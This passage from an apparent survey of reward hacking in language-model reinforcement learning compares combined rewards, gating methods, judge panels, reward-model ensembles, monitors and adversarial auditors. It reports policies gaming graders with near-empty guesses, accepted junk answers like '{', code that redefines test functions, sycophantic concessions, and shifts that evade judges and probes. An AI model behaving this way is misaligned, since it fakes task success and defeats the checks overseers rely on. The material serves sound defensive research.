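where each effect is the average drop in score after that kind of change. In the paper's example of a genuinely good summary, the effects were 0.08 and 0.15, so G is 0.35. A high G suggests that the response owes its score to its format. People label some responses as gamed or honest, and the researchers use these labels to choose the cut-off.

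The test is one of three detectors that Akter and colleagues combine. Another detects a drop in the correlation between the judge's scores and human scores, which fell from 0.84 to 0.61 over ten checkpoints when they trained against GPT-4. On 1,200 responses that people had labelled, the full system had a precision of 74.2% and a recall of 78.6%. In that set, 17.1% of responses were gamed, so for every 1,000 responses the system would catch about 134 of the 171 gamed ones and wrongly flag about 47 others. Its warnings typically came three checkpoints before people noticed a decline in quality.

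The paper says that its formula gives a G between 0 and 1, but its example of gaming has a format effect of 0.31 and a content effect of −0.12, which gives 1.63. A good paraphrase also shouldn't change a response's quality much, so a small content effect doesn't prove that the content is poor. The detector's precision fell to 65.9% on attacks designed with full knowledge of how it works. The test is also unlikely to catch errors that don't depend on format, such as the wrong total that Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge accepted for the children's pictures.

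## What happens when several rewards are added into one score?

When developers add rewards for different qualities, such as correctness, brevity and speed, into one score, training tends to favour whichever reward is easiest to earn, even if each one measures its quality accurately. For example, a policy that earns one point for a correct answer and one for a short answer may learn to give short, wrong answers. Combining graders that measure the same quality is a separate problem.

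### Why the easier reward wins

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) models the problem with two rewards, each worth 1 or 0. The primary reward is for what the developers care about most, such as correctness. The auxiliary reward is for something easier, such as brevity. For each prompt, the policy can give up, aim for brevity or aim for correctness.

Giving up earns nothing. Both of the other choices earn both rewards with probability η, which the paper calls compatibility. The rest of the time, aiming for brevity earns only the brevity reward. Aiming for correctness earns only the correctness reward with probability ρ, the primary success rate, and otherwise earns nothing. These are the results with η = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9:

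| | Aim for brevity | Aim for correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 10% | 10% |
| Correct only | 0% | 81% |
| Short only | 90% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 9% |
| Average sum of the two rewards | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Average true reward | 0.19 | 0.829 |

The true reward in this example gives correctness a weight of 0.9 and brevity a weight of 0.1. Aiming for correctness yields more than four times as much true reward as aiming for brevity, but aiming for brevity yields the higher summed score.

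Li and colleagues prove that training then ends with the policy always aiming for brevity, whatever it did at the start. The theorem covers any symmetric rule (one that treats the two rewards as interchangeable) that scores earning one reward above earning none, and earning both at least as high as earning one. It also requires η and ρ to be below 1 and assumes an idealised version of GRPO in which every update equals its average.

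The proof compares the two choices case by case. In 10% of cases, both choices earn both rewards. In the other 90%, aiming for brevity always earns exactly one reward, while aiming for correctness earns one only 90% of the time. A symmetric rule gives the same score whichever reward is earned, so aiming for brevity never scores lower and sometimes scores higher. The average difference is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. A higher reward never lowers a response's advantage in GRPO, so aiming for brevity always has the higher average advantage.

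The policy can still aim for correctness more often at first, because it is also learning not to give up. Once it has almost stopped giving up, the remaining choices are correctness and brevity. Advantages within a group average zero, so the average advantage is then positive for brevity and negative for correctness. In a simulation where the policy began by aiming for correctness 45% of the time and brevity 5% of the time, the true reward rose and then fell. After about 10,000 updates, the policy aimed for brevity 99% of the time.

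This outcome is harmful only if the developers care enough about correctness relative to brevity, meaning ρ × w > v, where w and v are their true weights for correctness and brevity. The example meets this condition, since 0.81 > 0.1. The model also keeps ρ fixed, so it leaves out the policy's improvement at the task, which is the main purpose of training.

### What happened in real training runs

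Li and colleagues tested the idea on maths and programming problems. In every run, the primary reward was for a correct answer or a program that passed all its tests. They tried four auxiliary rewards:

- a maths response under 200 tokens
- a negative final answer, which is right for only about 5% of the problems
- a program that runs in under 60 milliseconds
- a program that stops within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did on these problems

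The table shows Qwen3-4B's pass@4, the share of problems for which at least one of four responses is correct. The last row shows the researchers' own method, which counts the auxiliary reward only when the response is correct.

| Training reward | Brief | Negative | Under 60 ms | Under 3 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.076 | 0.076 | 0.459 | 0.459 |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 0.634 | 0.593 | 0.593 |
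| Equal sum | 0.220 | 0.041 | 0.350 | 0.108 |
| 0.9 correctness + 0.1 auxiliary | 0.213 | 0.616 | not reported | not reported |
| Gated | 0.581 | 0.632 | 0.595 | 0.585 |

With the equal sum and the brevity reward, the policy's average response shrank to nine tokens, just enough for a guess in the required format. Its pass@4 was still higher than before training, probably because many of the starting model's responses were cut off before reaching an answer. They averaged 497 tokens, and the limit was 512. Comparing the policy only with the starting model would have hidden the failure. With the reward for negative answers, nearly all the policy's answers were negative. With the 3-millisecond reward, the policy mostly wrote programs that exited immediately.

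More elaborate ways of combining the rewards mostly failed too. Scaling each reward separately before adding them led to the same collapse, and so did adjusting the auxiliary weight during training to reach a target rate. Another rule gave credit only to responses that earned both rewards. When the second reward was for brevity, this rule also produced nine-token guesses, because a correct but long solution earned nothing.

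With the negative-answer reward, the accuracy of a larger model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, kept up with correctness-only training for most of the run, then collapsed. It ended at 4.4%, compared with 70.8% for correctness alone. A short trial run could easily have ended before the collapse.

A summed score can fail even when every term has a sensible purpose, unlike the deliberately useless negative-answer and 3-millisecond rewards. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter agent to answer questions by searching. The score rewarded overlap with the correct answer and support from the retrieved text, and penalized excessive searches, repeated searches and badly formed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the training score rose to about 0.50 while exact-match accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. The run later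 collapsed. Doubling the maximum response length, in case answers were being cut off, only postponed the collapse.

The accuracy figures are uncertain. Two evaluations of a later version of the agent, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. This 7.7-point gap, which Verma hasn't resolved, is larger than the fall in accuracy.

### Why a small weight may not be enough

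Giving the auxiliary reward less weight does not always prevent collapse. Li and colleagues tried auxiliary weights from 0.1 to 0.5 on Qwen3-1.7B with the negative-answer reward. Lower weights delayed the collapse, but every run ended with almost entirely negative answers. The 0.1 weight did work for Qwen3-4B with the same reward, so whether a given weight is safe may depend on the model.

The reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group. Suppose none of eight responses is correct and two have negative answers. With an auxiliary weight of 0.1, the rewards are 0.1, 0.1 and six zeros. The two negative answers each get an advantage of +1.73, the same as if they were correct and earned a reward of 1. With a weight of 0.001, the advantage would still be +1.73.

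The weight has an effect only when the group also contains a correct answer. If one of the other six responses is correct and earns 0.9, its advantage is +2.62, while the negative answers get −0.13. A small weight therefore works only on problems that the policy sometimes solves. In simulations where no response could earn both rewards and ρ was 0.2 or lower, the policy settled on the auxiliary reward even when its weight was a thousandth of the primary reward's.

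Not dividing by the standard deviation would preserve the effect of the weight. In the two-reward model, aiming for correctness then wins if the auxiliary weight divided by the primary weight is less than ρ. An auxiliary weight of 0.1 and a primary weight of 0.9 would be safe where ρ is above about 11%, but not on harder problems. In the training runs, leaving out the division didn't prevent the collapse when the weights were equal.

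### Gating the auxiliary reward

Li and colleagues call their method Trust-Anchored Gating. It chooses one reward as the anchor and gives no credit for the others unless the response earns the anchor. With one auxiliary reward, the score is

score = P × (1 + λA) / (1 + λ)

where P is the anchor, A is the auxiliary reward and λ sets the size of the bonus. With λ = 1, the value in the main experiments, a response scores 1 if it is correct and short, 0.5 if it is correct and long, and 0 if it is wrong. In the worked example, the average score is now 0.10 for aiming for brevity and 0.505 for aiming for correctness. The researchers prove that, with correctness as the anchor, the idealised training always ends with the policy aiming for correctness, provided that ρ is above 0 and η is below 1.

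On Qwen3-4B, gating shortened maths responses by 44% compared with training on correctness alone, and pass@4 fell by about 5 percentage points. Performance fell further for two Llama models with a limit of 128 tokens. Both had 76.6% accuracy when trained on correctness alone, but 65.7% and 62.7% with gating.

A gate can lower accuracy in this way because a short method can earn more than a more reliable long one. With λ = 1, a long method that is always right earns an average reward of 0.5, while a short method that is right 60% of the time earns 0.6. Reducing λ did not fix this on Qwen3-1.7B, where accuracy stayed between 25% and 28% as λ varied from 0.25 to 4, compared with 31% when only correctness was rewarded. Part of the reason is probably that the advantage is divided by the standard deviation of the rewards. If all eight responses are correct and only one is short, the short one gets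 an advantage of +2.65 for any positive λ.

*CONCUR* (Leng, Si and colleagues, 2026) measured the harm from this effect. The researchers trained models on maths, programming, instruction following and writing together. Every task had a gated length reward, and writing also had a gated score from a learned reward model. On a failing response, an auxiliary reward could not exceed the primary reward. The researchers standardized each reward within its group before adding the rewards together.

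On Qwen3-4B-Base, removing the gated rewards raised the maths score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Ranking correct answers by length caused the damage in maths, whether or not the group also contained wrong answers. Standardizing also magnifies tiny differences. If seven correct answers have the same length score and an eighth scores 0.01 less, the eighth gets a standardized score of −2.47. In a group with four correct answers that have full length scores and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets only −1.87 from both rewards combined. Training can therefore penalize a slightly long correct answer more than a wrong one.

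CONCUR changes the standardized auxiliary scores as little as possible while making them agree with the primary reward. A response with a higher primary score can't have a lower auxiliary score, and all responses with the maximum primary score get the same auxiliary score. Suppose three writing responses have primary scores of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, and standardized length scores of 0.5, −1.1 and 0.6. The first two length scores are in the wrong order, so CONCUR replaces both with their average, −0.3, and leaves the third unchanged.

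With the default version of this method, the maths score rose from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. But the maths policy no longer got any reward for giving the shorter of two correct answers, and it did less well on the length reward. Removing the gated rewards completely still gave better maths and programming scores on OLMo-3-7B, one of the three models tested. Developers therefore still have to decide how much accuracy to give up for brevity.

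### Which reward should be the anchor?

Someone has to decide which reward to trust before using a gate. Li and colleagues train a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps, measure how far each copy has moved from the starting model, and choose the reward whose copy moved least. They assume that an exploitable reward will push the model towards unusual behaviour, such as nine-token answers.

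The test measures the KL divergence per token between each trained copy and the starting model, using text written by the trained copy. Text from the starting model would rarely contain a new exploit, so it would show little about how unusual the exploit was. On Qwen3-1.7B, the divergence was 3.47 per token for the copy trained on brevity and 0.29 for the copy trained on correctness. The test selected correctness in every experiment.

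That result depends on measuring movement per token. If the brevity copy wrote 9 tokens per response and the correctness copy wrote 300, their total movements per response would be about 31 and 87, and a test based on those totals would have chosen brevity. Measuring per token is a reasonable way to compare responses of different lengths, but the choice of reward shouldn't depend so heavily on it.

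The test could also select a reward that can be gamed through behaviour that is already common. In the simple model, the movement needed to learn a behaviour completely is −ln(p), where p is how often the starting policy does it. If the starting policy uses an exploit in 20% of responses and solves the problem in 5%, the movements are 1.6 and 3.0 respectively, so the test would select the exploitable reward. This is a serious weakness, because *Which Loopholes Get Found?* found that policies first learn to exploit patterns that are both fairly common and often accepted.

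Li and colleagues acknowledge that small movement doesn't guarantee a good reward, and they assume that at least one reward has no unusual shortcut. They didn't test a gameable anchor, such as a judge that accepts "{" as a correct maths answer. Under the formula, that answer would score 1 because it is also short, while a correct solution over the length limit would score 0.5. The gate would then make the exploit more attractive than it would be with the judge alone.

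Leng and colleagues face a milder version of this problem on writing tasks, where a judge provides the primary reward and CONCUR makes the auxiliary rewards follow the judge's ranking. The gains were smaller when a judge from another model family scored the same responses, which suggests that some of the improvement was specific to the training judge.

### When the policy almost never earns the anchor

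A gate also fails if the policy hardly ever succeeds. Verma uses a gate that opens gradually for the search agent:

score = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (other rewards − penalties)

where F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry model. The multiplier F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F1 is 0.5 and 0.73 when F1 is 1. A wrong answer can no longer earn points for looking well supported. But it also avoids the penalties, so a wrong answer after 20 searches scores the same as one after a single search.

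According to Verma, the gate stopped the gaming, and a run without it continued but gave worse results. The book also reports that training on F1 alone collapsed, with the agent searching excessively, so removing every auxiliary reward didn't work either. The evidence comes from one author's small-scale runs, and the tests that remove individual parts of the reward are incomplete.

Verma warns that if F1 is close to zero on almost every attempt, the gate blocks the other rewards too, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from. With a strict gate and a success rate of 1%, only about 8% of groups of eight contain a correct response. In the other 92%, every score is zero and so is every advantage. An ungated sum would provide a signal in many of these groups, but that signal would teach the policy to pursue the auxiliary reward.

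Verma recommends making success more common before adding the gate, by fine-tuning on worked examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier problems. But fine-tuning can teach cheating if the examples contain it, as Khalifa and colleagues found. Partial credit can reward better guessing, and Verma notes that the agent could raise its F1 this way without searching better.

### When adding a term can help

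Adding a reward is less risky when the policy can earn it while still making a full attempt at the task. Guo and colleagues gave equal weight to correct answers and to putting the reasoning inside tags when they trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, and its accuracy rose greatly. Tags don't make a maths problem much harder, so the policy could earn the format reward on every attempt. In contrast, none of the three actions in Li and colleagues' model lets the policy reliably earn the auxiliary reward while also trying to be correct.

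Penalties for known exploits can work in the same way. Tarek and Beheshti (2025), in *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards*, trained models to answer multiple-choice medical questions, with their reasoning in one tagged section and their answer in another. Earlier work had found two exploits. Models sometimes stated the answer in the reasoning section without any reasoning, or wrote long explanations before that section. The researchers used this score:

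score = 1.0 × answer reward − 0.5 × early-answer penalty − 0.3 × structure penalty

The answer reward is 1 for a correct answer in the right format, 0 for a wrong answer in the right format, and −1 for a wrong answer in the wrong format. The early-answer penalty applies when the reasoning section closely resembles phrases such as "the correct answer is". The structure penalty applies when too many words come before the reasoning section.

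The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models on 1,000 questions and tested them on 200 questions from the same dataset and 200 from another. The hacking rate is the share of responses that show either exploit:

| Model and test | Accuracy without the penalties | Accuracy with them | Hacking rate without the penalties | Hacking rate with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, same dataset | 34% | 40% | 23% | 5% |
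| Qwen2.5-3B, other dataset | 19% | 19% | 45% | 20% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, same dataset | 41% | 42% | 11% | 6% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, other dataset | 20% | 15% | 32% | 36% |

The Qwen results are encouraging, but the Llama model had slightly more hacking and lower accuracy on the other dataset. The hacking rate was measured with the same detectors used for the penalties, so a policy that learned to reveal the answer in words they didn't recognise would appear to have improved. People who compared 150 pairs of responses strongly preferred the penalized Llama model to the original model, but their preference may come from the other training the penalized model received rather than from the penalties.

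A reward term isn't safe just because it is a penalty. In GRPO, deducting a point for every long answer has the same effect as adding a point for every short one, because the two scores always differ by 1. The medical penalties are less risky than a strict length limit because a model can avoid them by putting its reasoning in the right place, which doesn't make the question harder to answer.

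## Do combinations of checks, reward models and judges cover each other's errors?

Combining graders that measure the same quality helps when they make different mistakes, because one grader can catch what another misses. But reward models and judges often make the same mistakes, and training can produce responses that fool all of them. Requiring both of two graders to approve a response blocks more bad responses than accepting approval from either one.

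### Requiring agreement or accepting either verdict

Suppose two graders each accept 10% of bad responses and reject 10% of good ones, and their errors are independent. If a response has to pass both graders, 1% of bad responses get through (0.1 × 0.1), because both graders have to be wrong, but 19% of good ones fail (1 − 0.9 × 0.9), because either grader can reject them. If a response has to pass at least one grader, 19% of bad responses get through and 1% of good ones fail.

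Agreement helps less when the graders share errors. If each is wrong with probability e, and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong about the same response with probability

e² + ρ × e × (1 − e)

With e = 10%, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Both must approve: bad accepted | Both must approve: good rejected | Either may approve: bad accepted | Either may approve: good rejected |
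|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 19% | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

Requiring agreement removes 90% of the false positives when the graders' errors are independent, but only about half when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. J, Gupta and Joshi's measure of the remaining learning signal, is 0.8 for each grader alone and for both rules in every row, so the rules only trade one kind of error for the other.

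The trade can still be worthwhile, because policies exploit systematic false positives. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B usually accepted "{" as a maths answer, while xVerify almost never did. However correlated the two judges' errors are, a policy that always wrote "{" would earn the reward at most 0.4% of the time if both had to approve, but at least 84.7% of the time if approval from either was enough.

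Pairing a strict grader with a lenient one helps less. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) tested several graders on 750 answers to maths problems whose answers are hard to match. One rule accepted 38.6% of correct answers and 1.6% of wrong ones, while a reward model with a low cut-off accepted 91.7% of correct answers and 46.4% of wrong ones. If their errors were independent, requiring both graders to accept an answer would accept 35% of correct answers and 0.7% of wrong ones. Requiring only one of them to accept it would accept 95% of correct answers and 47% of wrong ones, including all the reward model's false positives.

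In Huang and colleagues' training runs, an answer earned a reward if either the rules or a language model accepted it. Adding General-Verifier to the rules improved the policy, but adding the fine-tuned checker let the policy earn rewards for answers such as "{".

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested whether judges from different companies make independent errors, using nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main test, the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The correct label was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

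Kohli measured how many independent judges would be as informative as the panel:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

where k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a φ of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would provide only about 2.6.

All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. Requiring a unanimous verdict wouldn't have eliminated these shared errors, because 9.1% of unanimous verdicts were wrong. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two other sets of items, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points.

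Changing how the votes were combined hardly helped. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and using a statistical method that estimates each judge's error rates. Even with access to the correct labels, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges. Some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the human annotators also disagreed, but differences in difficulty between items explained at most about a third of the gap.

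Kohli's judges graded fixed items, so the study doesn't show how a panel performs as a training reward, which is how *Judging the Judges* uses one. Shared errors would probably matter more in training, because a policy can learn to produce responses that fool most of the panel. For example, Liu and colleagues' policies fooled GPT-4.1 as well as gpt-oss-120b, although GPT-4.1 wasn't used in their training.

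### Averaging several reward models

The same limit applies to numerical scores. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, analyse an ensemble, a group of graders whose scores are combined into one. If n graders have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ² × (1/n + ρ × (n − 1)/n)

With five graders and a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls to 0.6σ². Adding more graders can't reduce it below 0.5σ².

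Afrin and Shihab also derive an upper bound on how much an ensemble overrates, on average, the response it ranks highest out of K. For light-tailed errors, and leaving out any error that is the same for every response to a prompt, the bound is √(2v × ln K), where v is the variance of the ensemble's error. When K is 32, the bound is 2.6σ for one grader, 2.0σ for five graders whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 1.2σ for five with independent errors, where σ is the standard deviation of a single grader's error.

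Comparing the graders' scores can't reveal errors that all the graders share. If every grader adds 2 points for bulleted lists, the scores look the same as they would if bulleted lists made a response 2 points better. Finding such an error requires outside information about quality, such as a human check or a known answer.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested ensembles in a set-up based on Gao and colleagues' experiment. A 7-billion-parameter gold model supplied the true reward. The researchers trained five smaller reward models on the same preference data with different random seeds, then compared three ways of combining their scores:

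- the average
- the lowest score
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance of the five scores

Suppose four of five models give an exploit a score of 1 and the fifth gives it 6, while all five give an honest response 1.5. The exploit wins if the scores are averaged, because its average is 2.0. It loses if the lowest score is used, which is 1, or if the variance is subtracted from the average with a weight of 0.5, which leaves 0. But if all five models give the exploit a 6, it wins under all three methods.

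In best-of-n sampling, the ensembles' final quality was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models. When Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between annotators, the gain rose to about 75% (70% in the paper's abstract). With these noisy labels, averaging the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimization, while the other two methods prevented it for up to 12,500 responses per prompt.

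Overoptimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The two cautious methods reduced it but eliminated it only when the researchers added a small KL penalty of 0.01. With a single reward model and noisy labels, eliminating it took a penalty of 0.2, which significantly reduced the policy's performance.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preferences. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. They could then compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, as Coste and colleagues' did.

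Ensembles of reward models helped more when their members had different pretraining. In best-of-n sampling for summaries, the selected summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members didn't. A larger reward model trained on the same data judged these comparisons, so it may share some of the ensembles' errors. In reinforcement learning, true quality fell least often when the members had different pretraining, but it still fell in some runs.

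The policies found exploits that every member of the ensemble rewarded. When the researchers trained for helpfulness, about half of the responses were lists, compared with roughly 8% in the preference data. Training for general quality doubled the length of summaries and made them copy more of the source. Training for factual accuracy made summaries shorter and led them to leave out numbers, which left fewer chances for error. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the members make the same mistakes about responses unlike their training data.

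The difference between the two studies may come partly from the labels. Coste and colleagues reversed labels at random, so the errors didn't favour any style of response. Human preferences can contain a consistent bias, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, and every reward model trained on them can learn it.

The best way to combine the scores remains unclear. Eisenstein and colleagues found that averaging them usually did as well as more cautious methods, and that taking the lowest score generally did worse. Cautious methods need the reward models to share a zero point, which ordinary preference training doesn't provide. The researchers therefore added a training term that pulls scores towards zero.

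Afrin and Shihab's more recent test found no method clearly better than averaging the graders' scores. Five graders chose among 32 answers to each of 120 grade-school maths problems. Averaging gave a correct answer for 10.0% of problems and the best single grader for 7.5%, a difference small enough to be chance. About 37% of problems had a correct answer among the 32, so even averaging usually missed it. The answers came from a very weak model, and the test involved no training.

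### HERO: a reward model inside a rule

Tao and colleagues' own method, Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization (HERO), gives a rule the final say over correctness and uses a reward model only to rank answers that received the same verdict. For each prompt, it divides the responses into those that the rule accepts and those that it rejects. It then rescales the reward model's scores so that s is 0 for the lowest response in each group and 1 for the highest:

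accepted: score = 1 − β + 2β × s

rejected: score = −α + 2α × s

With α and β at 0.05, HERO scores accepted answers between 0.95 and 1.05 and rejected ones between −0.05 and 0.05, so a rejected answer can't outscore an accepted one, however highly the reward model scores it. Trust-anchored gating also makes the extra reward depend on a trusted one, but it gives every wrong response zero, whereas HERO ranks wrong responses.

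Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base, after some initial fine-tuning, with three sets of maths problems. One had 2,000 problems on which the rule had accepted a sample solution, another had 2,000 on which it had rejected one, and the third combined 1,000 of each. They called the first kind easy to verify and the second hard to verify, although a rejected solution may simply have been wrong. In this table, the first figure in each cell is average accuracy on four easy-to-verify benchmarks, and the second is average accuracy on two hard-to-verify ones:

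| Training problems | Reward model alone | Rule alone | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 56.4 / 54.6 | 58.3 / 57.1 | 62.0 / 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 55.1 / 53.7 | 47.4 / 54.2 | 56.8 / 56.5 |
| Mixed | 55.1 / 54.0 | 56.1 / 58.9 | 58.8 / 64.1 |

Before reinforcement learning, the scores were 48.2 and 47.1. HERO also had the highest averages in all three settings with a second starting model, OctoThinker-8B. The improvement is fairly consistent, but its size is less certain. HERO's largest gains were on the hard-to-verify benchmarks for Qwen3-4B, which GPT-4o graded, and Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o can accept empty answers. The reward model's scores on all four easy benchmarks are also identical for the hard and mixed training sets, which is unlikely for two separate runs.

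Adding the two rewards together did much worse than HERO. Tao and colleagues gave the rule a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 and trained on the easy-to-verify problems. Accuracy on the easy benchmarks was between 55.9% and 58.7%, about the same as with the rule alone. On one hard benchmark, models trained on the sums scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the rule and 73.2% for HERO. The reward model therefore added almost nothing to the rule, though the sums didn't cause a collapse.

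Most of HERO's advantage seems to come from ranking rejected answers. When the researchers used the reward model only for these answers, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on easy-to-verify tests and from 62.2% to 68.4% on hard ones. When a rule alone sets the reward, a group of eight rejected answers has no effect on the policy. HERO can still use such a group, by favouring answers that are nearly right or that are correct but unusually formatted.

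The same feature creates a risk when the rule rejects all eight answers, which happens most often on hard problems. The reward model's scores alone then determine which answers training reinforces. If one rejected answer scores clearly higher than the rest, ordinary GRPO can reinforce it as strongly as a lone correct answer, because GRPO divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Without that division, the rejected answer's advantage would be only about a tenth of a correct answer's.

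HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. A weight that multiplies every score for a prompt cancels out when GRPO divides by the scores' standard deviation, so it has an effect only if training skips that division or applies the weight afterwards. Tao and colleagues report that this weighting adds 1.2 points on easy tests and 3.8 on hard ones.

Tao and colleagues measured HERO's accuracy but tracked gaming only in runs that used the reward model alone. In runs on hard-to-verify problems, the average reward rose from below 5 to above 40 in 150 steps, while accuracy on MATH500 fell from about 75% to zero. Accuracy remained stable in those on easy-to-verify problems. HERO's bands prevent a policy from exploiting the reward model to score higher than it would with a correct answer, but its rejected answers could still get worse over time. Tracking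 HERO's reward and accuracy in the same way would show whether they do.

A program can limit a judge's score in a similar way. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents that use tools, can cap the score at 0.2 when a response shares no words with the documents the agent retrieved. This keeps the judge from giving a high score to an answer unrelated to the documents, although a policy could avoid the cap by copying a few words from them.

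### Adding a judge to unit tests

A judge can also withhold reward from code that passes its tests by cheating. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B on LeetCode problems, giving 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiled. The model could cheat by redefining the function that ran the tests. They penalized responses that a monitor flagged as reward hacking and ran every experiment ten times.

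One monitor was a much larger judge, Qwen3 235B, whose prompt described reward hacking in general but didn't mention this exploit. Another was a probe, a small classifier that reads the policy's internal activations. The researchers set both to flag 5% of honest responses in a validation set. Code earned the full reward only if it passed the tests and wasn't flagged, which is a form of agreement rule.

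In most runs, the policy still learned to cheat. With the judge, it solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than a policy trained without the loophole. With the probe, it solved slightly fewer than before training.

The cheating code also changed in ways that suggest the policy had adapted to the judge. Among cheating responses, 29% had an explanation after the code when a judge was monitoring, compared with 5% without monitoring. The share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. These features made the judge less accurate, but the correlations were only about −0.03, so each explains very little of the judge's failure.

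The probe failed in two stages. First, the policy found cheating responses that the probe already missed. Once cheating was common, training changed the policy's internal activations so that the probe scored the same kind of text lower. The penalty alone caused this change, without any direct training signal from inside the probe.

Random errors did less harm, as in Egashira and colleagues' experiments. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 90% or 70% of the time and made their mistakes at random. The simulated monitors prevented cheating at least as well as the real ones, even when the real ones had been at least as accurate before training. The researchers estimate that, with the 90% monitor, cheating earned an average of 0.8 points and an honest attempt about 1.25. Honest attempts earn more when problems are easier, and easier problems did reduce cheating.

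Stronger judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen3 235B but made GLM 5.1 less accurate. Wong and colleagues used what they learned to design better monitors for medical advice and biographies, and some of these held gaming at or below its level before training.

The coding experiment therefore shows that a judge can become a new target, but it tested only one exploit, so it doesn't show whether a judge would catch special-casing, where the code recognises the tested inputs. Special-casing may be harder to spot than a rewritten test function, since Deshpande and colleagues found that detectors struggled with exploits that depended on the meaning of the code. A judge that sees only the final code would also be unlikely to notice a copied solution, such as those that models recovered in Maco-RL.

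### Training a model to find and discount exploits

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) look for a reward model's weaknesses before training the final policy. They train a "hacker" to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. At the same time, they train an "auditor", a small network that uses the reward model's internal activations to estimate the probability that a response is genuine.

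Some of the hacker's high-scoring responses are legitimate, so the researchers select examples that score higher than the response people preferred and whose activations differ from those of the rejected response in an unusual direction. The auditor also trains on earlier exploits that it failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget them as the hacker changes.

In the second stage, the researchers freeze the auditor and train a new policy on

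reward = reward-model score × (probability that the response is genuine)^γ

With γ = 2, a response the auditor rates 90% likely to be genuine keeps 81% of its score, while one rated 25% likely keeps about 6%. The formula works only with positive scores, because shrinking a negative score toward zero would raise it.

These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B. The ensemble column averages several reward models, which also provides a recent test of Eisenstein and colleagues' approach:

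| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | One reward model | Ensemble | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a user's wrong objection | 34.1% | 67.6% | 49.8% | 36.4% |
| Average length of a summary, in tokens | 142 | 341 | 219 | 157 |
| Games coding tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 40.6% | 18.4% |
| Solves coding problems on hidden tests | 31.6% | 37.1% | 36.5% | 38.4% |

The ensemble prevented about half of the increase in giving in to users but less than a third of the increase in gaming tests. The auditor did much better on both. Part of its advantage comes from the hacker's examples, because retraining the reward model on them without an auditor reduced the two rates to 43.1% and 32.3%.

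Among responses the reward model scored highly, genuine ones and exploits had nearly identical scores before the discount. After the discount, genuine responses kept 79% to 82% of their reward and exploits kept 5% to 7%. The auditor wrongly flagged 4% to 7% of genuine responses and missed 5% to 9% of exploits.

These figures probably overstate how well the auditor would handle harder cases. Beigi and colleagues also report the AUC, the probability that the auditor ranks a random genuine response above a random exploit. It was 0.82 for responses that give in to users, but the error rates for that exploit imply an AUC of at least 0.85, so the error rates must come from a different, easier set of responses.

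Unfamiliar exploits are a bigger problem. The method gives some protection against them, but much less when they are unlike those the hacker found. Auditors trained on either giving in to users or excessive length could recognise the other with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When either the training or the test exploits involved code, the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.62. When used during training, an auditor that had learned only about giving in to users reduced test gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, while one trained on code exploits reduced it to 19.6%.

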